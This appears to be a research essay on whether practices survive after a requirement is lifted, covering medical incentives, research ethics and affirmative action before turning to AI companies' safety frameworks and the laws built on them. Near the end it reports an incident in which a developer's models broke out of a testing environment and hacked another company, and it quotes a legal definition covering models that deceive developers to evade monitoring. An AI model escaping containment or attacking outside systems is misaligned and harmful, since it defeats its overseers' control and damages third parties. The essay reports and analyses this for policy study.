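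Doctors may have kept giving the advice but stopped recording it. Laboratory results are better evidence of the care patients received because they enter the record automatically. The share of patients with an underactive thyroid who had thyroid tests fell by 12.1 percentage points, and the share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7. Doctors therefore probably did stop providing some care, though much less than the counselling figure suggests.

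Officials tended to drop targets that doctors already met reliably or that officials considered less important, so those 12 were not a random sample. Scotland avoided this problem in April 2016 by abolishing the whole scheme, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 measures at 979 Scottish practices and 7,921 English ones. Three years after the abolition, Scotland had fallen 40.2 percentage points behind England in recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness, and 22.8 points behind in foot checks for people with diabetes. Blood pressure control was 13 to 19 points worse, depending on the illness. There was no significant difference in flu vaccination or in the use of drugs that prevent clots in heart patients.

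The blood pressure figures probably exaggerate the harm, because patients whose pressure had not been measured were counted as uncontrolled. Morales and colleagues also had only three yearly data points before the change and three after, which is not much for estimating a trend.

Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For 31 measures that lost their payments, they could compare later performance with the earlier trend:

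| Kind of care | Measures | Median change three years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|
| Complex checks, such as foot screening | 7 | −46.1 points |
| Simple checks, such as taking blood pressure | 7 | −18.0 points |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | 11 | −12.7 points |
| Treatments and vaccinations | 6 | −2.8 points |

Doctors had not routinely recorded some of the complex checks before the scheme paid for them, so part of that drop may be because doctors stopped writing them down again.

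Ho and colleagues found no correlation between how well medical practices had done on a measure before the payments ended and how far their performance fell afterward. Officials had removed some targets because nearly everyone met them, but high compliance under payment was a poor sign that doctors would continue without it.

An earlier study, *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014), was more reassuring. It examined eight targets that the scheme dropped in 2006 and 2011, using records from 644 practices, and found that performance generally stayed stable. Doctors still checked the blood pressure of 92–94% of patients with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke. However, the scheme still paid practices for controlling those patients' blood pressure, which they couldn't demonstrate without measuring it. Kontopantelis and colleagues pointed out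 that every activity they studied was still indirectly or partly paid for. The stable results therefore don't establish that the checks had become entrenched.

Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, studied checks on people with serious mental illness. Rates of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks changed as soon as payment stopped, and again when it returned. Patients who also had a condition such as diabetes had high rates of checks, which is unsurprising because their doctors monitored them more closely.

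### An American comparison

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organization, paid bonuses to its medical facilities in northern California rather than to individual doctors. In *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators*, Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues (2010) used records from 35 facilities and 2.5 million adult patients to follow two kinds of screening for which Kaiser stopped paying bonuses.

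At Kaiser, eye screening for people with diabetes rose from 84.9% to 88.1% over five years with a bonus, then fell to 80.5% over four years without one. Cervical cancer screening rose from 77.4% to 78.0% over two years with a bonus, then fell to 74.3% over the next five years without one. Both rates fell below their starting points. Cervical screening began to rise again when Kaiser restored the bonus in 2006.

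Lack of money probably wasn't the cause, because Kaiser moved the bonuses to other targets and a facility could earn about as much in total as before. Staff seem to have shifted their attention to the targets that now earned bonuses.

Eye screening also fell about twice as far as cervical screening, in less time. When Kaiser ended the eye-screening bonus, it stopped sending facilities lists of patients to remind. For cervical screening, it kept giving clinicians a printed list of the tests due at each visit, and it kept reporting each facility's rate. The printed prompts may have slowed the decline, but this comparison has no control group, and the two tests differ in many other ways.

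We can't tell from the British or Californian figures whether patients were worse off overall. Lester and colleagues noted that a small loss in one area might be worth accepting if staff improved care in another.

### Universities and research ethics

The closest parallel to a company that rewrites its safety framework is American universities' withdrawal of a voluntary pledge. A set of federal regulations called the Common Rule protects people who take part in research that a federal agency conducts or supports. An institution that wants federal money for such research promises to follow these rules in a document called a Federalwide Assurance. For years, the form also included a box that an institution could check to pledge to apply the Common Rule to its other research.

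Some institutions had forgotten the legal effects of checking the box. NCURA Magazine (2024), a publication for research administrators, reported that institutions were often surprised to learn that the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had authority over their studies that received no federal health funding. They sometimes failed to report serious problems in those studies promptly, even though their own assurance required it.

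Relias Media's *Experts*, an undated trade article, cites OHRP figures in which 37% of institutions had unchecked the box for all the federal rules. Another 32% had kept the pledge only for the basic rules, leaving out the additional protections for groups such as prisoners and children.

Universities that stopped pledging to apply federal rules to all their human research didn't necessarily stop reviewing the studies the pledge no longer covered. The University of Nevada, Reno limits its pledge to federally funded studies and allows more flexible oversight of other studies that pose no more than minimal risk. Its *Flexibility Policy* (2026) says that participants in those studies receive commensurate protections, and its *Institutional Authority for Human Research Protection* refers to equivalent ones. The university therefore kept a general obligation to protect participants after it stopped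 requiring the same procedure for every study.

Other universities apply the federal rules more widely by policy. Under the University of Utah's *Non-Federally Funded Research* and UMBC's *Non-Federally Funded Research* (2025), the review board follows the same regulations whoever pays for a study, with some exceptions. The two policies have almost the same wording and are both numbered 105, so one university may have copied the other or both may have used a common template. A university can have such a policy with or without the federal pledge, so these two are evidence that wider review is normal, but weak evidence that it continues after a requirement is withdrawn.

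All of this evidence is about written policy. To know whether review itself survived, we would need to know how many studies boards examined before and after the change, and how thoroughly. Some persistence would be unsurprising, because a university with federal grants needs a review board anyway, a few more studies add relatively little burden, and journals or private funders may insist on ethics approval. Universities also chose whether to withdraw the pledge, and many of those that did probably already had a substitute ready.

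The choice may be disappearing. OHRP said in June 2025 that it planned to remove the box from the form. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP—Tackles Oversight After ‘Unchecking the Box’* (2026) reported in January 2026 that OHRP had not followed up, after losing its director and other staff. In March 2026, OHRP updated the assurance to reduce the burden on institutions and clarify how the rules apply to research that the federal health department conducts or supports.

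### Employers that stopped being federal contractors

President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required federal contractors to take affirmative action in employment. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each workplace and update it every year. The plan identified jobs where the company employed fewer minority workers or women than the local supply of qualified people would suggest, and set goals and timetables for correcting this. Even in 2004, a peak year for enforcement, officials reviewed only about 1% of covered workplaces. A company's duty lapsed when it stopped holding contracts, but the order still bound other contractors.

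Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used this turnover to study what happens when the requirement is withdrawn. His main sample was 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later lost that status between 1978 and 2004. In an event study, he aligned the workplaces by years before and after each change in status, then compared them with workplaces that had never held a federal contract. The data came from forms on which employers reported their staff's race to the government.

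Before a workplace came under the order, the Black share of its staff followed the same trend as elsewhere. Five years afterwards, the share was about 0.8 percentage points higher, or between one and two people in a workplace of 170, the average size in the sample. In the five years after the duty ended, the share rose by about another 0.8 points.

The share's growth slowed when the duty ended, from about 0.32 points a year just before to about 0.17 afterwards in the main estimate. The slower rate was still roughly the same as when employers first came under the order, and growth hardly slowed at all in a smaller sample that Miller could follow for the whole period. Workplaces with more experience as contractors also kept more of their growth rate.

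The hope of winning another contract probably doesn't explain why employers kept going. Miller compared workplaces that later regained contractor status with those that never did, and the Black share of employees continued to rise at a similar rate in both groups. Only about 8% of former contractors that had gone four years without a contract held one the next year, yet the increase continued.

Miller suggests that employers had made a lasting investment in better hiring, which he calls "screening capital". A company that mainly hires people recommended by its current staff will usually know more about applicants who resemble those staff, and will make more mistakes when it judges others. Personnel specialists, job tests or contacts with new schools can improve its judgement, but they cost money. A duty to hire more people from the group it judges badly makes that investment more worthwhile.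 Once the company has paid for these improvements, it can continue to use them without the duty.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Other researchers had found that contractors used more formal screening methods than comparable employers, but Miller's data recorded only who worked at each place. He could see that the outcome lasted, but not whether former contractors still wrote plans, kept specialists or used the same tests. He also couldn't rule out that managers had changed their opinion of Black workers, or that new Black employees had recommended friends.

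*Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Miller and Segal, 2012) supports part of the result. It examined police forces and other law enforcement agencies that had to adopt hiring plans after discrimination lawsuits. The plans raised the Black share of employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. The gain did not erode in the 15 years after the plans ended, but the share stopped growing. Police officers hired under a plan may have stayed in their jobs, which would preserve the share without any lasting change in recruitment. Slow turnover can't by itself explain the continued growth at private employers.

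Other research on contractors conflicts with Miller's findings. He cites a 2016 study by Kurtulus in which the effect was less than 0.1 points and vanished within four years of an employer's becoming a contractor. Miller replies that such studies count former contractors as unregulated even though the order still influences them, which hides part of its effect. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, used his method for the years 2000–2014 and found that winning a contract had no effect on the hiring or employment of any minority group. The order may have become ineffective by then. Another possibility, which unlike the first would be a sign of entrenchment, is that employers without contracts had adopted the same hiring procedures, so becoming a contractor no longer changed much.

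The former contractors in Miller's study were also still under some of the same pressure. The Civil Rights Act still applied to them, and many other employers were still under the order, so personnel managers could keep expecting the same practices of each other. Ending the order for everyone might have a larger effect than letting it lapse one company at a time.

### The order itself is revoked

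President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 through Executive Order 14173, dated January 21, 2025 (Siler-Nixon, 2026). Federal contractors no longer have to create affirmative action plans for women and minorities (Turnbull, 2026). But contractors and recipients of federal grants must now certify that they run no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that break anti-discrimination law.

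Another order followed on March 26, 2026. Earlier orders had targeted "illegal DEI" and so relied on existing employment law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but this one has its own definition of what is prohibited. It bans treating people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, promotion and contracting, and in access to training, mentoring or clubs. Federal guidance told agencies to put the ban into new contracts from April 24, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A contractor that breaks it can lose its contracts and the right to bid for others. Law and the Workplace (2026) adds that the order asks the Attorney General to prioritize suits against such contractors under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

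If a company now closes a mentoring scheme for Black managers, we can't tell whether the scheme depended on the old order or the company fears the new one. A scheme that survives is more informative, because it has lasted through both the repeal of the old order and the threat from the new one. But the company has good reason to rename the scheme or stop advertising it, so it may look weaker in public statements than it is. Researchers also can't compare these companies with contractors still under the old duty, because it ended for every contractor on the same day.

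Early accounts of what companies did are mixed. BDO's *DEI Compliance for Federal Contractors in 2026* (2026) gives a consultancy's impression, without a count, that some contractors audited their training, staff groups and purchasing for legal risk while others left their programmes alone. "Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI", a University of California, Berkeley, paper covered in HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*, examined company stock and revenue after the 2025 order. If the paper is right, companies that dropped their programmes to please investors misjudged the risk. But stock prices and revenue don't show how many programmes ended or how many diversity staff lost their jobs.

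Researchers could learn more from the parts of equal-employment work that the new orders leave alone, such as job postings and grievance procedures. Employers face no obvious legal risk in keeping these, so a decline in them would be easier to link to the end of the old order.

### What lasted, and why

The studies measured different things, which explains some of their disagreement.

| Case | Recorded activity | Actual conduct or outcome | Staff posts |
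|---|---|---|---|
| English family doctors, 2014 | Fell, by up to 62 points | Laboratory tests fell by about 12 points | Not measured |
| Scottish family doctors, 2016 | Care plans fell by 40 points | Vaccinations and heart drugs held up; blood pressure control is unclear | Not measured |
| Kaiser Permanente | Not separated from conduct | Both kinds of screening fell | Not measured |
| Universities | Some policies still promise protection | Not measured | Review boards remain for federal research |
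| Former federal contractors | Not measured | Black share of staff kept rising | Not measured |
| Diversity programmes since 2025 | Mixed reports | Not measured | Not measured |

Ease of stopping explains the medical results fairly well. Prescriptions for heart patients, which usually continue until somebody ends them, held up, while foot checks, which somebody has to find time for each year, fell. By the same reasoning, the practice of running an automated test before every AI release should survive longer than the practice of hiring biologists for weeks of questioning. Flu vaccination doesn't fit, since it held up even though someone has to give the injection every winter, but public campaigns or other funding may have supported it.

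Past investment can't be enough on its own to sustain a practice. Kaiser's facilities had invested heavily in redesigning their work, and British medical practices had reorganized theirs, yet performance still fell. Even after those investments, the checks still took up a lot of clinicians' time. By contrast, a better way of choosing among job applicants may take little more effort to use than a bad one.

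Former contractors may also have continued because better hiring was good for business, while a medical practice gained little from doing a check it wasn't paid for. These cases can't separate that explanation from sunk investment, because the contractors differed from the doctors in both investment and benefit. The two explanations also overlap in Miller's account, where the investment lasts because it still benefits the business.

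The history of personnel offices would lead us to expect that dedicated staff explain whether a practice survives. These studies provide less evidence for or against this explanation than for the others, because none of them counted staff positions. Kaiser's reminder lists and the universities' review boards are consistent with it. But review boards also have federal work to do, so they would exist even if nobody wanted them for anything else.

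The form of the old requirement may matter too. British practices were paid for each target, which regularly reminded them that the work was optional. For 14 groups of measures with data on both changes, Ho and colleagues found a median gain of 1.4 points three years after payment began and a loss of 3.9 points three years after it ended. One possible reason for the larger loss is that the money had displaced doctors' own motivation, as Zucker's view of sanctions would predict. The comparison is shaky, though, because it assumes that care would have kept improving at its earlier rate without the payments.

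The medical evidence suggests that doing something for a long time is not enough to make people continue it. Scottish doctors had worked under the scheme for twelve years when it ended. Over the five years to 2018–19, the share of patients with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan fell from 65% to 24%.

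## How did safety frameworks move from company policy into law?

In most of the fields described so far, a government or a funder set a requirement, and professionals then worked out how to meet it. Safety frameworks came before the legal requirements. Companies began writing them voluntarily in 2023, and in 2024 many promised to publish one. By mid-2026, the European Union and three American states had imposed legal duties based on the same kind of document.

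### Company policies and the Seoul pledge

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of safety frameworks to METR's work in 2023. The first company tried it that September. At this stage a framework was one company's internal directive, and other developers had little reason to feel bound by it.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

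The Seoul pledge looks like the beginning of a norm, since each company could now expect the others to publish. But the twelve published frameworks are weak evidence of what developers expect of each other, because a company might publish one to reassure customers or head off legislation. Other developers' reactions to the six companies that did not publish could be better evidence. Criticism or reluctance to work with those companies would point to a norm, and if nobody much cared, there probably wasn't one. Five of the six are based outside the United States, so a norm might exist only among the large American developers.

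### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that deploy a model in Europe if it was trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies in other ways and may receive more requests for information. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

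The code is more specific than many of the companies' own frameworks. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must usually have independent evaluators test a new frontier model, and the code recommends giving those evaluators at least twenty business days with it.

A company can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act applies either way. The code is therefore part of a legal requirement that leaves companies some freedom in how they comply. An observer could test whether its practices had become more than compliance by looking at a model that a signatory did not intend to offer in Europe. If the signatory still gave evaluators twenty days with that model, European law alone would not explain it.

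### What California requires

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Companies also took part in the debate. Anthropic, for example, published a proposal for transparency rules addressed to legislators.

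Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature declared that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

The adoption of company safety frameworks into law resembles the process Edelman described, in which courts came to accept employers' existing procedures as evidence of compliance. But employers had developed those procedures in response to a law, whereas frontier developers had largely settled the form of their frameworks before California passed its law. The legislature could therefore write that form into the statute.

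The full set of duties falls on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller ones have fewer.

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security and internal governance | Where the thresholds lie, which safeguards to use and how strict they are |
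| Review | At least once a year | Whether to change anything |
| Changes | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | What to change and how to justify it |
| New models | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by the time of release | Which tests to run and, within limits, what to redact |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Initially, whether an event meets the legal definition |
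| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Send the state a summary every three months | Another reasonable schedule, if it prefers |

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements about the framework, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer also violates the Act if it does not follow its own framework.

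### Writing the rules and rewriting them

Under SB 53, a company writes many of the rules that the state can punish it for breaking. The legislature requires the company to have a framework and follow it, and only the legislature can repeal that requirement, but the company writes the framework itself and can change it whenever it likes.

Suppose one developer promises that five biologists will test every new model for three weeks, while another promises "appropriate testing". If both cut their tests to one week, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that a week was appropriate. The penalty for breaking a framework therefore falls mainly on companies that make precise promises, which gives them a reason to make their next frameworks vaguer.

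The rule on changes gives the public some protection, because a company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and explain the change, which could be embarrassing. However, the company has until 30 days after the change to do this, so it could apparently loosen a threshold and release a model under the new version before outsiders had seen it. The Act also sets no standard for a good justification, so it might be enough to say that competitors have released similar models.

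There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the details. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that California trusts developers to design the practices and disclose evidence about them because developers hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. According to the paper, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be as it implements the Act.

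Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act does protect employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. An evaluator can therefore report her company for breaking its framework, but only if the framework is clear enough for her to recognize the breach.

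### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is very close to the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act uses the same language as the California law on the content of frameworks and borrows its language on transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. Kodama and Chen had described New York's framework rules as more detailed, but they wrote before the amendment was final.

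New York differs more in enforcement. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also issue regulations, including additional reporting duties, so it could make the requirement stricter without new legislation.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The law largely follows the other two state laws but also requires independent audits. Whistleblower protections and a duty to file information with the state start in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states.

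Several bodies now issue the requirement, which makes it harder to remove unless Congress replaces the state laws. But it is still a directive, and it is no more entrenched in professional practice than before.

New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, and California had built on what companies were already doing, so the three laws are not independent judgements that frameworks work. The developers had themselves agreed at Seoul to produce similar documents. Much of the agreement among the laws may go back to a few early decisions, as with Tolbert and Zucker's late adopters. OpenAI has since advocated the arrangement. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer welcomed the three laws as a step towards a common baseline.

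### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve published frameworks and counted how many contained each of nine elements. The right-hand column below compares those counts with the topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Required topic under SB 53? |
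|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | Yes |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | Yes |
| How the framework will be updated | 12 | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | No, only how assessments enter the decision |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Not as a separate topic |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
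| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | No |

The Act covers the most common elements, but popularity doesn't explain all of its choices. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release and nine set capability thresholds, but of the two, the Act requires frameworks to cover only the thresholds. A company could delete its halting conditions, often the most demanding promise in its framework, publish a justification, and still cover everything on California's list.

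METR's counts record whether a framework mentions an element, which is a fairly easy test to pass. Stelling and colleagues, of the organization SaferAI, used a harder test. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria from a risk-management scheme based partly on aviation, nuclear power and banking. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than a commitment such as "we will". One or two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

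Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined score there was 75%, and the median was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

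Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks, so 18% shouldn't be read as a failing grade for their actual safety work. A company with good practices and a short document would do badly. The benchmark was also deliberately aspirational, and frontier AI is much younger than aviation. The choice of evidence affects the ranking too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment that looked at more than frameworks gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

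Even so, the two comparisons together suggest that any norm among developers falls well short of good practice. Developers seem to expect each other to have a framework with roughly the usual headings. If they also expected each other to match the best commitments in the industry, the gap between 18% and 54% would be hard to explain.

Several companies' safety frameworks measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so a release counts as less risky if others have already released something similar. A company can therefore comply fully with its own framework while its safety standards fall along with its competitors'.

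The frameworks show less sign of shared professional norms. Most include neither internal audit nor independent risk officers, although other high-risk industries have well-developed ideas about both. Evaluators at AI companies may still share ideas about good testing that never reached the published text. Scoring the documents can't reveal this, but it would be visible if people at different developers independently objected to the same omissions.

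### A second document for the regulators

The new laws have led at least two developers to publish separate documents for legal purposes. In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in addition to its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements. The announcement names California's Act and the European code but does not mention New York or Illinois, whose framework rules are similar enough that the document may serve there too. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

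Having two documents helps compliance staff match each paragraph to a legal duty, but it also lets a company choose which promises it can be penalized for breaking. If SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the governance document, OpenAI could drop a commitment in the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law. A court might not accept that division, because the Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework also seems to fit that definition.

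The division is useful for studying entrenchment. The law requires the practices in the legal document, so their survival is little evidence of entrenchment for now. The practices that go beyond the law continue for some other reason, perhaps routine or the convictions of the safety staff, and may well be entrenched if they last. If the company gradually cuts them back to the legal minimum, the law will have replaced the earlier commitment instead of reinforcing it.

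Another risk is that the two documents end up with different readers. Lawyers could keep the governance framework accurate and up to date while engineers work from the other document, or from neither. To rule this out, an observer would need to see which document people open when they decide whether to release a model.

### System cards

System cards also existed before the law required anything like them. SB 53 calls its version a "transparency report", and a developer can comply by including the required information in a system card. Lawmakers evidently expected companies to keep producing their existing documents. New York made the same choice.

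System cards are more likely than frameworks to become routine. A company updates its framework occasionally but needs a new card for every major release, so staff get far more practice at writing cards. They can start from the previous card, ask the same teams for results and work to the launch date, and after a dozen launches hardly anyone needs to decide whether to write one.

The published cards are not enough to confirm that this happens. Stelling and colleagues noticed that cards varied in depth even between models from the same company, which suggests that developers still made many decisions afresh for each model. Some developers didn't always produce a card. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although its framework promised to share test results. If the card had been a firmly established step in xAI's release process, someone would have had to explain why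 it was missing before the launch could go ahead.

Since January 2026, California law has required frontier developers to publish the report, so regular publication is no longer much evidence of habit. The contents may be better evidence, because the legal minimum is modest. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic information such as its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large one must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under its framework. A report can meet these requirements without explaining a test in enough detail for an outsider to judge it.

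Researchers could compare each section of the cards from before and after the law took effect. If the sections that the law doesn't require stayed as long and detailed as before, something other than the law would be keeping them that way. But those sections might shrink, because a lawyer would see every extra claim as one the state could call misleading. In a partly similar case, British family doctors cut back on care they were no longer paid for.

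### The first year of enforcement

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026, a month after it took effect, that it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). By then, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly the law, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident it had complied.

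The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. If the unclear passage was in OpenAI's own framework, the company would have been relying on an ambiguity it had created. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In Fortune (2026) he summarized the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The accusation came from an outside group and was not an official finding.

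A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. It isn't obvious that a developer would have to report an event like this under SB 53. The Act counts something as a critical safety incident in four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
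- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour.

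A break-in that injured nobody and cost less than a billion dollars could qualify only under the last of these, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself later asked the state to strengthen the Act by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security controls. New York copied California's law and defines an incident in nearly the same way, so its law probably has the same gap.

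Outsiders will learn only a limited amount from the incidents developers report. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary. The summary may show how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which companies are getting better or worse.

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and he served a subpoena around the beginning of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises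 deceptive. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so a published safety promise can also create legal risk under general business law.

Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. In effect, he alleges decoupling, in which OpenAI had the policies but its staff followed other priorities. OpenAI replies that every major AI company has identified the same problem, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack. Neither account shows how much the company's written rules affected its daily work. A trial could produce better evidence than any study of published documents, because lawyers can demand internal messages and testing records and question the people who ran the tests.

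Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, the company will have to follow safety requirements that it can't rewrite by publishing a new framework.

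## Which commitments by frontier developers weakened, and why?

The standard account of how organizations abandon practices they once took for granted comes from a 1992 paper by the management scholar Christine Oliver. She called the process deinstitutionalization and traced it to political, functional and social pressures. Political pressure builds when a practice's supporters lose influence or powerful people decide it no longer serves them. Functional pressure comes from doubts about whether the practice works or is worth the resources it takes. Social pressure arises when people no longer share an understanding of why they do it, perhaps because those who knew have left. Organizations drop the practice once these pressures outweigh inertia.

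Aksom (2021), in *Deinstitutionalization revisited*, objects that practices people truly take for granted can't end this way. Someone who can't imagine doing without a practice never asks whether it still works, so its failure gives her no reason to drop it. On this account, organizations abandon only practices that became popular without ever being taken for granted. The objection is a useful warning against treating every cancelled policy as the end of an institution. But it is nearly true by definition, because it counts any abandoned practice as never institutionalized, even the office memo, which email mostly replaced.

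Aksom's dispute with Oliver matters little for AI companies' safety pledges. Aksom accepts that the pressures Oliver describes can end practices that are merely popular, and the pledges were less than three years old when Anthropic withdrew the best known of them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", each with safeguards for models of a given capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the pledge also covered deployment and stayed in the policy through version 2.2 of May 2025.

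The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored included an exception that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. To use this exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and gave rivals' conduct a much larger role. It is the source of the new terms in the table.

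| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | No unilateral commitment to pause |
| Standard for the company's own models | Reduce their risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers do | Carry out plans that Anthropic expects to achieve alone |
| Standard for the industry | None set out separately | Recommendations that Anthropic aims to match where it can be confident that relevant rivals do |
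| Future safeguards | Required at each safety level, though the higher levels were largely undefined | A public "roadmap" of goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments |
| Reports on overall risk | A forerunner in May 2025 | Every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

The change is easiest to see for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that, at that point, every frontier developer make a strong argument that not even users backed by the most powerful states could cause a catastrophe by misusing its models or stealing their weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and a published report on the results. It could keep these promises without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

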